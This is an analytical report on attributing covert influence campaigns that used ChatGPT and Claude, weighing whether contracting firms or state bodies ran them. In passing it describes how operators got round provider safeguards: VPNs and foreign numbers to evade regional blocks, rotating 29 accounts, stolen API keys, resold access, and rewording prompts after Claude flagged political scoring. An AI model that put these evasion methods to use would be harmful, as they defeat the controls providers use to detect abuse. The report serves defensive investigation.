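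In November 2024 Google named four Chinese public relations firms that work abroad and whose fake news sites it had removed from its search results. It calls the group Glassbridge. The Record and Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Google disrupts global pro-PRC influence campaign* list the firms as Shanghai Haixun Technology, Times Newswire, Durinbridge and Shenzhen Bowen Media. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Deindexes Chinese Propaganda Network* includes Shenzhen Haimai Yunxiang Media and describes four firms running two newswire services, so Times Newswire may be a service rather than a company. Citizen Lab tied Haimai to the Paperwall sites.

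An earlier report on Haixun, *Pro-PRC HaiEnergy Campaign Exploits U.S. News Outlets via Newswire Services* (Serabian, Kapellmann Zafra and colleagues, 2023), describes a campaign that used the firm's infrastructure and at least 72 fake news sites, and presents evidence of commissioned protests in Washington. Google judged that the Glassbridge campaign was likely connected to the Chinese government because the firms involved had links to one another, behaved alike, and published similar content that favoured Beijing. This evidence is about the firms and doesn't show who paid them.

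Graphika's *Glass Onion* came closer to identifying the clients. It linked the content of 43 web domains, some of which imitated the New York Times or the Guardian, to 30 Chinese companies. Graphika also found evidence that the firms had used the domains in contracts to promote bodies linked to the Communist Party, but could not tell whether those bodies knew that the news outlets were fake. Some clients, including party bodies, may have believed they were buying real foreign press coverage. A Chinese tea culture institute, for example, announced that "overseas official media" had broadcast an interview with its representative, and linked to the imitation sites.

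Two of the same sites also carried an article against Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and 41 accounts belonging to the Chinese operation Spamouflage repeatedly posted links to it. Graphika did not show that the article was paid for under any of the contracts.

### The user linked to Chinese law enforcement

The February case may not have involved a contracting firm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics.

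In mid-October 2025 the user also asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister, after she criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, so the operators had apparently gone ahead without its help.

OpenAI could check parts of this report against public posts. The user claimed that the operators had launched a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found small numbers of posts using the hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, and many of the accounts were created in the same weeks. The user had described the plan before the posts appeared, so the user was probably not just writing up somebody else's campaign.

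Other details connected the user to older operations. The user wrote that the teams had built a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" to publish dissidents' personal information. The same phrase appeared in the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in May 2024. In 2023, Meta had attributed Spamouflage to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user also described faking the death of the dissident Jie Lijian with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a hoax in 2023.

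Nobody has been able to check the larger claims, such as 300 operators in the user's province and activity on more than 300 foreign platforms. An official reporting on a programme has much the same reason to exaggerate as Social Design Agency had when it reported to the Kremlin. The user's admission that platforms had removed almost 200 accounts in the first few days of the Takaichi campaign makes the report more believable, though the removals would also have been a convenient excuse for poor results. The most popular meme OpenAI found on Pixiv had 108 views.

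This evidence points to a type of state institution but does not identify a specific one. OpenAI goes beyond this evidence when it writes that Chinese law enforcement appears to be carrying out a strategy with at least hundreds of staff, because the staff estimate comes from the user's own reports.

### Data Center Bandwagon

The users in the cluster OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon" wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, since OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. They asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips about the auctions in which an American grid operator buys generating capacity in advance. The message was that data centres had pushed up capacity prices and that households would pay. Accounts on X then posted the material with links to real news stories.

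Much of the content therefore made an argument that many Americans also make, based on legitimate reporting. The deception was that the operators posed as Americans. The same cluster asked for insults against Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", but the model refused to write personal attacks on him. The operators also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and wrote to a YouTuber to encourage a former Chinese police officer to talk about American policy failures.

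OpenAI concluded that the operators were likely a social media team at a private technology company that worked for provincial-level governments. Its best published evidence is a set of work reports that the users uploaded or asked ChatGPT to edit. One report on Facebook recommended believable everyday personas, a mix of ordinary posts and paid advertisements, and backup accounts kept separate to hide the coordination from the platform. The users also asked for code to automate logins on several platforms.

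These documents show an organised team that expected platforms to look for it, but a government office could also have written them. OpenAI must have had a more specific reason to conclude that a company was responsible, perhaps a name in one of the reports, and it hasn't published that reason. It adds only that the activity appears consistent with a commercial ecosystem that serves the party's priorities, and links to ChinaFile's study, whose data ended more than five years earlier.

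The evidence linking the firm to a client is weaker still. OpenAI says the company does work for provincial governments, but doesn't claim that one of them ordered the data centre posts. A provincial government has no obvious interest in the price of American electricity, though it might have been carrying out national policy. The company may also have had another client or been practising. A police customer is a much more plausible client for the attacks on Teacher Li, which could have come under a different contract. CyberScoop's news article on the findings, *OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI did not directly attribute either campaign to the Chinese government or to people acting on its behalf.

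### Tech and Tariffs

OpenAI called the other cluster "Tech and Tariffs". Its users asked for cartoons and comments accusing the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology, and specified that the cartoons should show Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping. They also generated antisemitic comments, attacks on dissidents, and material in Italian, Japanese and the Traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan.

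The evidence about the operators' employer is mostly the vocabulary they used. They asked for "public opinion" risk assessments of protests, school bullying, crowds in Shanghai, petitioners and traffic enforcement. OpenAI considered these requests consistent with people associated with the public security system (the police). One user called the accounts they ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for groups that flood platforms with comments. OpenAI concluded that the activity was likely in line with the Communist Party's interests, but could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

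That restraint was right, because a company that monitors the internet for a police force has to use the police's categories, and ChinaFile found police forces buying this kind of service. A request about traffic enforcement might come from an officer or from a contractor whose customer is the Lanzhou traffic police. The term "water army" is even less helpful for telling them apart, since it is everyday language.

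OpenAI also linked this cluster to accounts on X whose owners falsely claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the link depends on their public behavior. They repeatedly reposted or otherwise interacted with the Tech and Tariffs accounts. Once, accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

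This makes a connection likely, but it might be a commercial one. If two customers bought reposts from the same seller of fake accounts, the same accounts would amplify both, and they would probably be equally new and have equally few followers. OpenAI was similarly cautious about an image about President Marcos that both one account and Nine—emdash Line used, saying the overlap was not enough to prove that the operations were connected.

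| | Data Center Bandwagon | Tech and Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the prompts | Simplified Chinese | Simplified Chinese |
| Connection | VPNs | VPNs |
| Work reports | Plans for personas, Facebook growth and avoiding detection | OpenAI mentions some but does not describe them |
| Telling phrases | None published | Police-style risk assessments; "water army" |
| Posts on X | Matched text and images from ChatGPT | Matched text and images from ChatGPT; shared reposts and quotes with accounts attacking OpenAI |
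| Account creation dates | None published | Late 2025, for accounts that quoted the same post |
| Level of attribution | A type of firm and a type of client, both unnamed | China, with a possible police connection |

In both clusters, the language and the VPNs are evidence only of where the users were. Many people outside mainland China also write Simplified Chinese and use VPNs, although people in countries where ChatGPT is available have less need for a VPN. The matches between generated text and posts on X are the strongest evidence for both clusters, but they show only that the ChatGPT users supplied text to the fake accounts.

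### Anthropic's attempt to tell a contractor from a state office

In several surveillance cases in its September 2026 report, Anthropic had to judge whether a contractor or a state office was responsible, and it rated its confidence. In one case, a Chinese-speaking user had Claude turn messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups into profiles of people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units. With Claude's help, the user then approached some of them in Syrian Arabic and offered money for information. The user also planned mass complaints and a bot network against journalists in the Uyghur diaspora.

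Anthropic judged with low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security and not a state organ. The user drafted bids and brochures for surveillance platforms, aimed at government offices, which a company has much more reason to do than a security bureau. But the user also picked out targets with relatives in Xinjiang, and Anthropic notes that anyone who wanted to use those relatives as leverage would need China's domestic security services. This suggests a state organ, though a contractor could have passed the names to its client.

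In another case, Anthropic had medium confidence that a contractor was using Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents and foreign media for officials, but high confidence that the same actor was behind two linked clusters of accounts. By contrast, OpenAI used "likely" for both the Bandwagon operators' country and their employer, although its published evidence for the country was much better.

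### The accounts that X announced in August

On 27 August 2026 X announced that it had identified a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about AI and energy. According to TechSpot (2026), at least two of X's example images had already appeared in OpenAI's June report. Many people nonetheless took the announcement as a new discovery.

Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher who had studied the mislabelled Venezuelan accounts, searched an archive of suspended accounts for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January. The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that at least 59 of the accounts had no engagement, and that each had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill told Business Insider that "no real humans" had seen the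 posts and that they were clearly connected to OpenAI's case.

His search would have missed posts without that hashtag, so 90 is a minimum. The result suggests that X had removed at least some of the accounts months before it told anyone about them. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) could not establish what X would do about the rest of the bot farm.

X did not publish a list of accounts or name an operator. Its announcement supports OpenAI's finding that the fake accounts existed. It may also support the finding that they were Chinese, if X concluded this from its own records and not from OpenAI's report. It gives no information about the company or its clients.

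In 2022 outsiders could learn much more from such an announcement. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, recalls that Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks from China and Iran that had targeted the US midterm elections. The researchers could count 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) had no likes. She points out that X has not disclosed how much engagement its 200 accounts got or what the other 199,800 were doing. DiResta worked on the 2022 analyses at Stanford and has an obvious interest in defending them, but that doesn't change what X left out.

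### How politicians and investors used the findings

OpenAI found no evidence that the data centre campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's lead investigator, told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that he saw no sign the operators had succeeded. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave Tech and Tariffs a score of 1 on the Breakout Scale and the other June campaign a 2.

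The claim that China was behind local opposition predated the report. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had said that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was foreign "dark money". Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) also covers Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre planned in Utah, who accused a local non-profit and a political consultancy of working for the Chinese government. He said his staff had studied "the IP addresses", but platforms don't normally show outsiders the addresses people post from. O'Leary did not answer NPR's questions. Both organisations denied the claim. The non-profit's tax documents showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the past decade.

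A week before OpenAI published its report, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote to the FBI and two White House advisers to ask for a briefing on foreign influence. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive*, the letter relied partly on a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which blamed Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and left-wing groups. The institute's report offered little direct evidence, and several groups it named denied having Chinese money.

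OpenAI's findings gave Burgum and O'Leary's claims a more credible source, but those claims were about money for activists, while OpenAI described fake accounts posting cartoons and reported no payments to anyone in the United States. Linvill told NPR that he could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but that his team had not found much and that the people talking about data centres were real.

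Later accounts stated the attribution more firmly than OpenAI had. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, begins with operators working "on behalf of Beijing" but later correctly describes a company that contracts for provincial governments. Gizmodo wrote of "state-backed Chinese hackers", although OpenAI had described neither hacking nor a state order. DiResta writes that after X's announcement, politicians described 200 accounts within a larger network as 200,000 accounts creating opposition to data centres.

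Others were more careful. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, accused the party of working to divide Americans but said there were "legitimate questions about data centres", Madhyamam reported. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, also a Republican, said in August that his restrictions on data centres had nothing to do with China and came from listening to constituents.

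The dates also suggest that this campaign didn't move opinion. Linvill's posts were all from January. In a University of Pennsylvania survey, opposition to new local data centres rose by 12 points, to 61%, between February–March and early August. Accounts that X had suspended after two or three posts can't have caused that rise, though an undiscovered Chinese effort could in theory have contributed.

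Satter (2026) reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters it was not familiar with OpenAI's research but opposed "groundless attacks or smears against China". This statement is too general to count as evidence about the company or the provincial governments. OpenAI had named neither, so the embassy could hardly have been more specific.

### OpenAI as investigator and target

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because it needs data centres and because somebody was spreading false stories about a leak of its users' data. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) called the timing convenient, because partly foreign opposition suits a company that presents its building programme as a contest with China. X has a similar interest, since its owner, Elon Musk, also has AI companies that run on data centres. Samuel Woolley, who studies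 propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said that every report he had seen on Chinese data centre propaganda came from a large technology company with a "vested interest".

Although OpenAI was an interested party, it wrote that the campaigns had failed, put one of them in the lowest category of the scale, and described the public's concerns as genuine. Nimmo and his colleague Albert Zhang had established reputations in this field before they joined the company. According to OpenAI (2026), Nimmo had worked at DFRLab, Graphika and Meta, and Zhang at ASPI.

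OpenAI's interest is easier to see in what it chose to emphasise. It published a separate report on these two small campaigns, but had presented the February case alongside romance scams and other operations. It gave no number of accounts, comments or cartoons for either campaign, so readers can't tell how much of the Bandwagon team's work concerned data centres and how much concerned Chinese dissidents. It also compared the false stories about ChatGPT with earlier Chinese campaigns against rare earth companies, arguing that both industries were priorities in Beijing's five-year plans. A shared motive is weak evidence of who ran a campaign, and OpenAI, which proposed this one, was also the supposed victim.

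Some readers may also find it suspicious that Chinese operators would attack American AI with ChatGPT, which leaves a record with the company they are attacking. OpenAI called the choice ironic and said it could not determine the reason. The choice is less strange given that OpenAI sees only the operators who use its products, and the February user's reports described teams that relied mainly on models they ran themselves. The Bandwagon users may have been employees who found ChatGPT better for making English comics and editing their reports.

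The conflict of interest affects some claims more than others. Linvill, who has no stake in building data centres, found posts that matched the campaign and confirmed that they had failed. Nobody outside OpenAI can check its claim that the operators worked for a government contractor, which is the claim most useful to people who want to call the opposition foreign. OpenAI could reduce the problem by naming the company, as it did with STOIC and Comm&Sense. Researchers could then search procurement records for its contracts, and the company could reply. OpenAI has not explained why it withheld the name. It may have been too unsure of the name to publish it, but in that case its claim that the company had government clients is equally doubtful.

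## What model-usage records can and cannot show

OpenAI's claim that a government contractor made the data centre cartoons is based on model-usage records. These are the prompts, outputs, uploaded files, and sign-up, payment and connection data that an AI provider holds about an account. A social network also has sign-up and connection data, but it mostly sees the posts that operators decided to publish. An AI provider may also have the drafts, the plan, the manager's comments and the report to the client, often before anything appears online. Journalists usually need a leak to get such documents. However, operators choose which parts of the job to give to the model, so the provider rarely has all the documents.

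### Reports and instructions

OpenAI disclosed "Dark Clark", a Russian operation aimed at Latin America, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). The operators mainly used ChatGPT for office work. They mostly wrote internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), and in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign content.

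The reports described a research platform called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. OpenAI found that the operators appeared to control it through an invented woman named Mia Clark, who hired and paid local researchers. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the center published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. The researchers apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. A social network would have had little reason to suspect them, since they were real people doing honest work.

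The operators also reported that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Lima, Peru, while posing as the regional education authority. The emails told the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, the first operation it had disrupted at that level.

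The news stories showed that a school had held an event, and the operators said in their report who had arranged it. But anyone who had read the stories could have made the same claim afterwards. A draft of the email from before the event would be much better evidence, like the early plan against Sanae Takaichi.

Some records contain orders from people other than the user. In an operation that OpenAI called "No Bell", a user wrote articles about African politics and pasted in Russian-language edits and feedback, which the user attributed to a manager. The user also explained that an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team, a motive that readers of the article could only have guessed.

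In another case, OpenAI could see some of the instructions passed between operators in different countries who were defending Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina. A user in Pakistan, whom OpenAI connected to a for-hire actor, asked ChatGPT to help carry out someone else's instructions, which required each fake account to post 20 times a day and asked for daily updates. A Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT translate a different set of instructions into English, apparently for a colleague in Pakistan. This is unusually good evidence of who was giving orders to the contractor, but the Russian speaker may have been a middleman, and OpenAI did not name a client.

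### Two groups of Iranian users

Three accounts that Anthropic described in September 2026 were much easier to attribute because the users said where they worked. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so they had used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get in. In their conversations with Claude, however, they repeatedly named their locations, roles and institutions:

- the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (ICCO), which belongs to the culture ministry
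- the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad
- the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization

Anthropic also relied on evidence beyond these statements. The documents had the institutions' branding in their footers, public sources confirmed the roles of some of the people, and connection data helped link one account to a director-level official at Bina.

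The users' requests probably revealed whom they worked for. They had Claude draft a nine-part international influence portfolio for the ministry and plans for the supreme leader's funeral, and it is hard to write a ministry's official plans without naming the ministry. They also had little reason to lie to Claude about their employer. Anthropic says each user worked "within or on behalf of" an institution, so some may have been contractors.

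OpenAI learned much less about the Iranian users behind "Bogus Bylines". They also used VPNs, and they wrote mostly in Persian. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish English articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the group's social media comments, which drew little engagement, in Category 2.

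OpenAI said the activity looked like the work of a commercial actor running a campaign for hire, but it could not identify the actor, even though the users had written internal reports with ChatGPT. A provider with access to such reports may still not learn who the author works for. A pitch to an editor has to name the invented journalist but doesn't need to mention the company or its client.

### What happens outside the model

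Anthropic says its visibility into an operation "ends once it's live". After that, the company depends on public posts, data from other companies and press reports.

Anthropic's investigation of four accounts that supplied Russian state media shows how much usage records can miss. Anthropic had high confidence that the users passed their work to state outlets. For one user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, it found only one exact match, a Telegram post with about 2,000 views. It also matched a post by Sputnik Africa on X and some copy that went on air in Russia, but it could not say what share of the outlets' output had passed through Claude.

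The matches were still useful for attribution because the outlets published the text under their own names. When an anonymous account posts generated text, as in most contractor cases, a match does not show who employs the writer.

Providers can also misjudge how far an operation spread. In 2024 OpenAI put "Stop News", a Russian operation aimed at Africa and Britain, in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) lowered the rating to Category 2.

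Providers also miss planning that happens offline. Anthropic removed an account in Bangui, Central African Republic, that a Russian speaker had used to run the output of the local station Radio Lengo Songo. The user reused templates and standing instructions, and Anthropic concluded that most of the planning had happened offline before the user wrote any prompts.

### Other models

Operators often use more than one company's models. The people behind Stop News used ChatGPT to write video scripts and then a video prompt for each part of a script, apparently for use with another company's model. The videos, which had an AI-generated newsreader, appeared on TikTok and YouTube. OpenAI could not tell which services had made them, so it didn't know which company to ask for records.

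Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer has no record of how people use it. The user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement wrote that teams in their province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI could not confirm this. But the posts it found online did not appear to come from its own models, which suggests the operators wrote them by hand or with another tool. OpenAI knew about the campaign only because the user asked its models for help with planning and paperwork.

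Threat reports from AI providers cover only operators who used a commercial model for some of their work and whom the provider noticed. A contractor that runs all its models on its own computers would not appear in them. Providers can tell one another about operators who move between their services, as OpenAI did in the Kenyan case, but nobody can send such a tip about an operator using a downloaded model.

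### Whose account it is

Most of the foreign operators in these cases used VPNs, but the provider could still see what language they wrote in and what hours they worked. Operators who use many accounts are harder to investigate, because each account contains only a small part of their work.

In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce invented news for livestreams aimed at rural supporters of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image prompts. The operator's software always requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts at a time, so these totals correspond to 100 batches, or three to four per account on average. Any one account would have looked fairly unimportant, but the identical batches probably helped Anthropic connect them.

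Anthropic traced the activity to a single person in Gaibandha District but found no proof that the Awami League had directed or paid for the work. The content consistently favoured the party, as a volunteer's would have. The operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", which is good evidence of an intention to deceive but does not show whether there was a client.

Payment records can mislead investigators too, because customers can give false details. All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates Russian influence networks, obtained two invoices, one for ChatGPT and one for Claude, and wrote about them in *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026). The billing address was a building in central Madrid where tourists rent apartments. The ChatGPT invoice was in the name of a man who had worked at the French embassy in Bangui and whom pro-Russian media there had smeared.

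The researchers traced the email addresses on the invoices to the Central African coordinator of Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group. They say Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, now controls the network. Someone with only the invoices might have blamed a Frenchman who was one of the network's targets.

Sometimes the real account holder has nothing to do with the activity. Anthropic describes hackers who stole a company's API key (the code that lets its software use the model) and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The records would point to the innocent company. Anthropic also found criminals who sold cut-price access to Claude, secretly sent their customers' requests to a different model, and collected the Anthropic login details of anyone who signed up. Those customers' prompts would not reach Anthropic,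 and the criminals could have used the stolen logins themselves.

These were hacking cases. Anthropic says that influence operators also reached Claude through third-party services that hid their internet addresses, but it has not reported that any of them used a stolen key.

### Boasts, sales pitches and cover stories

Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". Like the Social Design Agency, they were reporting to the people who judged their work.

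The operators' boasts also make it harder to tell which organisation they belonged to. They claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and for graffiti against him in Buenos Aires, both of which others had already linked to Politology. They also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner. OpenAI said this suggested a connection but that it couldn't determine whether the same organisation was behind both.

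Its caution was justified. People who claim other groups' work as their own might well claim Politology's. They could also have asked about the network because they were its rivals or wanted to copy it. The claims would be more convincing if they included details the press had not reported about the graffiti or the false story.

Sales material also describes work that may never have happened. In the operation OpenAI called "Fish Food", users generated content for Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services Rybar could offer to unnamed clients, including managing accounts and placing paid articles in French-language media. The user also asked it to edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000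 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the pitches. Rybar may never have found a buyer, or the work may have been hard to see from outside.

Users may also mislead the model. The operator in Bangui had Claude score the radio station's staff, partly on their politics, and recommend which to dismiss. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator described it in neutral terms and kept the scoring. An investigator who read only the later prompts might have mistaken the scoring for ordinary personnel management.

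### What matching text proves

A match between a model's output and a post online shows who supplied the text, but not who runs the account that posted it. In Fish Food, one user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. One tweet, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views. Another, posted by an account with 827 followers, had 57. None of the accounts that posted the user's comments had declared a connection to Rybar.

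OpenAI could not establish how the text got from ChatGPT to these accounts, which sometimes also posted material its models had not written. Rybar could have run the accounts in secret or paid their owners to post. The owners could also have been customers who paid Rybar.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users in Russia who generated posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank with a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia. OpenAI's models had not written the articles on the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. An article about Germany mentioned "the Svetofor coalition", apparently a result of machine translation. "Svetofor" is a Slavic word for "traffic light", the nickname of a former German government.

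The website gave an address in Israel, and OpenAI found signs that a few real people there might have represented the institute at conferences and submitted articles for it. OpenAI said it could not determine how these people were related to the institute or to the users in Russia. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), however, calls the think tank "Israel-based".

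The Russian users may have created the institute and recruited unsuspecting Israelis, much as Mia Clark recruited researchers. The institute may instead have hired the users to do its publicity, or both may have been working for someone else. The posts would have matched ChatGPT's output in all three cases.

Connecting a client to a campaign is also difficult when the same accounts are used for other work, as the Stop News accounts were for gambling advertisements. An invoice for one of those advertisements, if OpenAI had found one in the accounts' files, would have identified a customer, but not the one who wanted articles about France's role in Africa.

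### What outsiders can test

Providers rarely publish usage records, so outsiders rely on summaries. After All Eyes on Wagner shared its findings, OpenAI matched the invoices to a group of accounts and suspended them. It told the researchers that the users had mostly translated and summarised press reviews about the Central African Republic and done open-source research. Anthropic initially said only that it was investigating.

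In September, Anthropic said that a tip from the same researchers had led it to the Bangui account, whose user it judged to be Politology's local media coordinator. It credited the researchers with independently confirming the identities of people in the network. Each side had evidence the other lacked, so their agreement adds some support, though less than two separate discoveries would.

The evidence of SVR involvement comes mostly from a leak of Politology's internal documents. IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026) describes a draft strategy that promised SVR help, for example in getting Russian "influence agents" into the leadership of the UN mission in the country. Anthropic called the Bangui operation "state-directed". Its own findings support part of that description, since the user coordinated with Russian state media and prepared material for the director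 of the Russian House, a cultural centre in Bangui. Anthropic relied on an existing assessment of who controlled Politology.

Outsiders can check more when an operation publishes under stable names. OpenAI did not name the outlets that ran the Bogus Bylines articles, but reporters found some of them. According to NPR, NBC News found that the Middle East Monitor, a British site, had published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. The site has since removed their author pages. The reporters could confirm that the fake bylines existed and that editors had accepted the articles, but not that the prompts were in Persian or that a commercial firm was responsible.

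### From the firm to the client: an illustration

An example with invented figures shows why near certainty about a firm does not carry over to its client. Suppose an AI provider finds an account that writes posts praising an energy ministry. A marketing firm's company card paid for the account, and the firm's staff log in from its office, so the provider is 99% sure the firm is responsible. The client could be the ministry or someone else, and the provider initially considers these equally likely.

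The ministry would give such a job to this firm 30% of the time, and other possible clients would do so 20% of the time. The firm's involvement is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the ministry was the client. If the odds that the ministry was the client started out even, they become 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance. Stronger evidence that the firm did the work would hardly change this figure, because other clients also use the firm.

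The provider then finds a progress report in the account that names the ministry as the client. Suppose an account like this would contain such a file 30% of the time if the ministry was the client, but only 3% of the time if it wasn't (the firm might have been preparing a sample for a sales pitch, for example). The file is ten times as likely if the ministry was the client, so finding it multiplies the odds by ten, to 15 to 1, or a probability of about 94%.

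But firms in this business may often exaggerate whom they work for. If an account would contain such a file 10% of the time even when the claim was false, the file is only three times as likely when the claim is true. The odds that the ministry was the client are then 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. The table also shows the results if the provider initially thought the chance was only one in five.

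| What the provider knows | Chance that the ministry paid, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | 60% | 27% |
| The firm, and a file naming the ministry (ten times likelier if true) | 94% | 79% |
| The firm, and a file naming the ministry (three times likelier if true) | 82% | 53% |

The starting estimate matters a lot and usually comes from context, such as who benefits from the posts. If a company publishes only its final level of confidence, readers can't see what it assumed.

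A second file by the same user would be weaker evidence than the first, because a user who exaggerated in one report would probably do so in the next. If the provider treated the files as independent and multiplied the odds by three again, the chance in the middle column would rise from 82% to 93%, when the true figure might barely move. A bank transfer from the ministry would be much stronger evidence, because the firm could not produce one by exaggerating, but the AI provider would not normally have a record of it.

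## How the cases compare

Fourteen main cases from 2018 to 2026 involved, or may have involved, a hired operator. There is now good evidence of a particular client in five of them.

| Case | Level the first threat report or accusation reached | What identified the firm | What identified the client | Who supplied the client evidence | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuelan accounts, 2018 | An operator in Russia | Undisclosed Twitter data; Twitter never named the firm | Nothing | Nobody | Twitter corrected the country; the firm and any client remain unknown |
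| Smaat, 2019 | Firm, with the label "state-backed" | Undisclosed Twitter data | Only a list of government customers | Smaat | Open: nobody has shown what those customers ordered |
| Fazze, 2021 | Firm | Undisclosed Facebook data; emails to influencers | Nothing | Nobody | Open |
| Doppelganger, 2022 | Place | Undisclosed Meta data; later, invoices and device records | Notes of Kremlin meetings | FBI | Documents confirmed the firms and the client |
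| STOIC, 2024 | Firm | Undisclosed Meta and OpenAI data; exposed code | Officials, messages, documents | New York Times and Haaretz | The ministry denies it |
| Romanian TikTok campaign, 2024 | Resemblance to a Russian operation | The agency's own statement | Tax findings; party officials' statements | Snoop; the party | Journalists corrected the client; Russia's wider role is open |
| Comm&Sense, 2025 | Firm | Undisclosed OpenAI data | Nothing | Nobody | Open |
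| InfinitUs, 2025 | Client | Contract; former employees | Contract, progress reports, a cheque | A senator, then Reuters | Reuters supported it; the embassy denies it |
| LKM, 2026 | Firm | Undisclosed Anthropic evidence | Nothing | Nobody | Open |
| BBS Bilisim, 2026 | Firm | "Clear links" that Anthropic has not published | Nothing | Nobody | The firm denies it; the Malaysian inquiry has stalled |
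| Kenyan marketer, 2026 | One unidentified person | No firm identified | Nothing | Nobody | Open |
| UAE network, 2026 | Client | No firm identified | The operator's own files | Anthropic | Open |
| Data Center Bandwagon, 2026 | A type of firm and a type of client | Work reports; perhaps more that OpenAI withheld | Nothing that names one | Nobody | Outsiders confirmed the accounts only |
| Dark Clark, 2026 | Place | No firm identified | Nothing | Nobody | Open |

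### Where the evidence about clients came from

In four of the five cases, the evidence about the client came from outside the accounts. Reporters, tax inspectors or the FBI obtained a contractor's papers, found people who knew about the deal or traced the payments. Meta and OpenAI named the contractor in several cases, but never the client.

The UAE network is the exception among the main cases because the operator's instructions to Claude named the officials who were to receive the work. Outside the main cases, Meta linked networks to people associated with governing parties in Croatia and Bangladesh, and Anthropic linked three Iranian accounts to state institutions. But those users seem to have worked for, or close to, the organisation that benefited.

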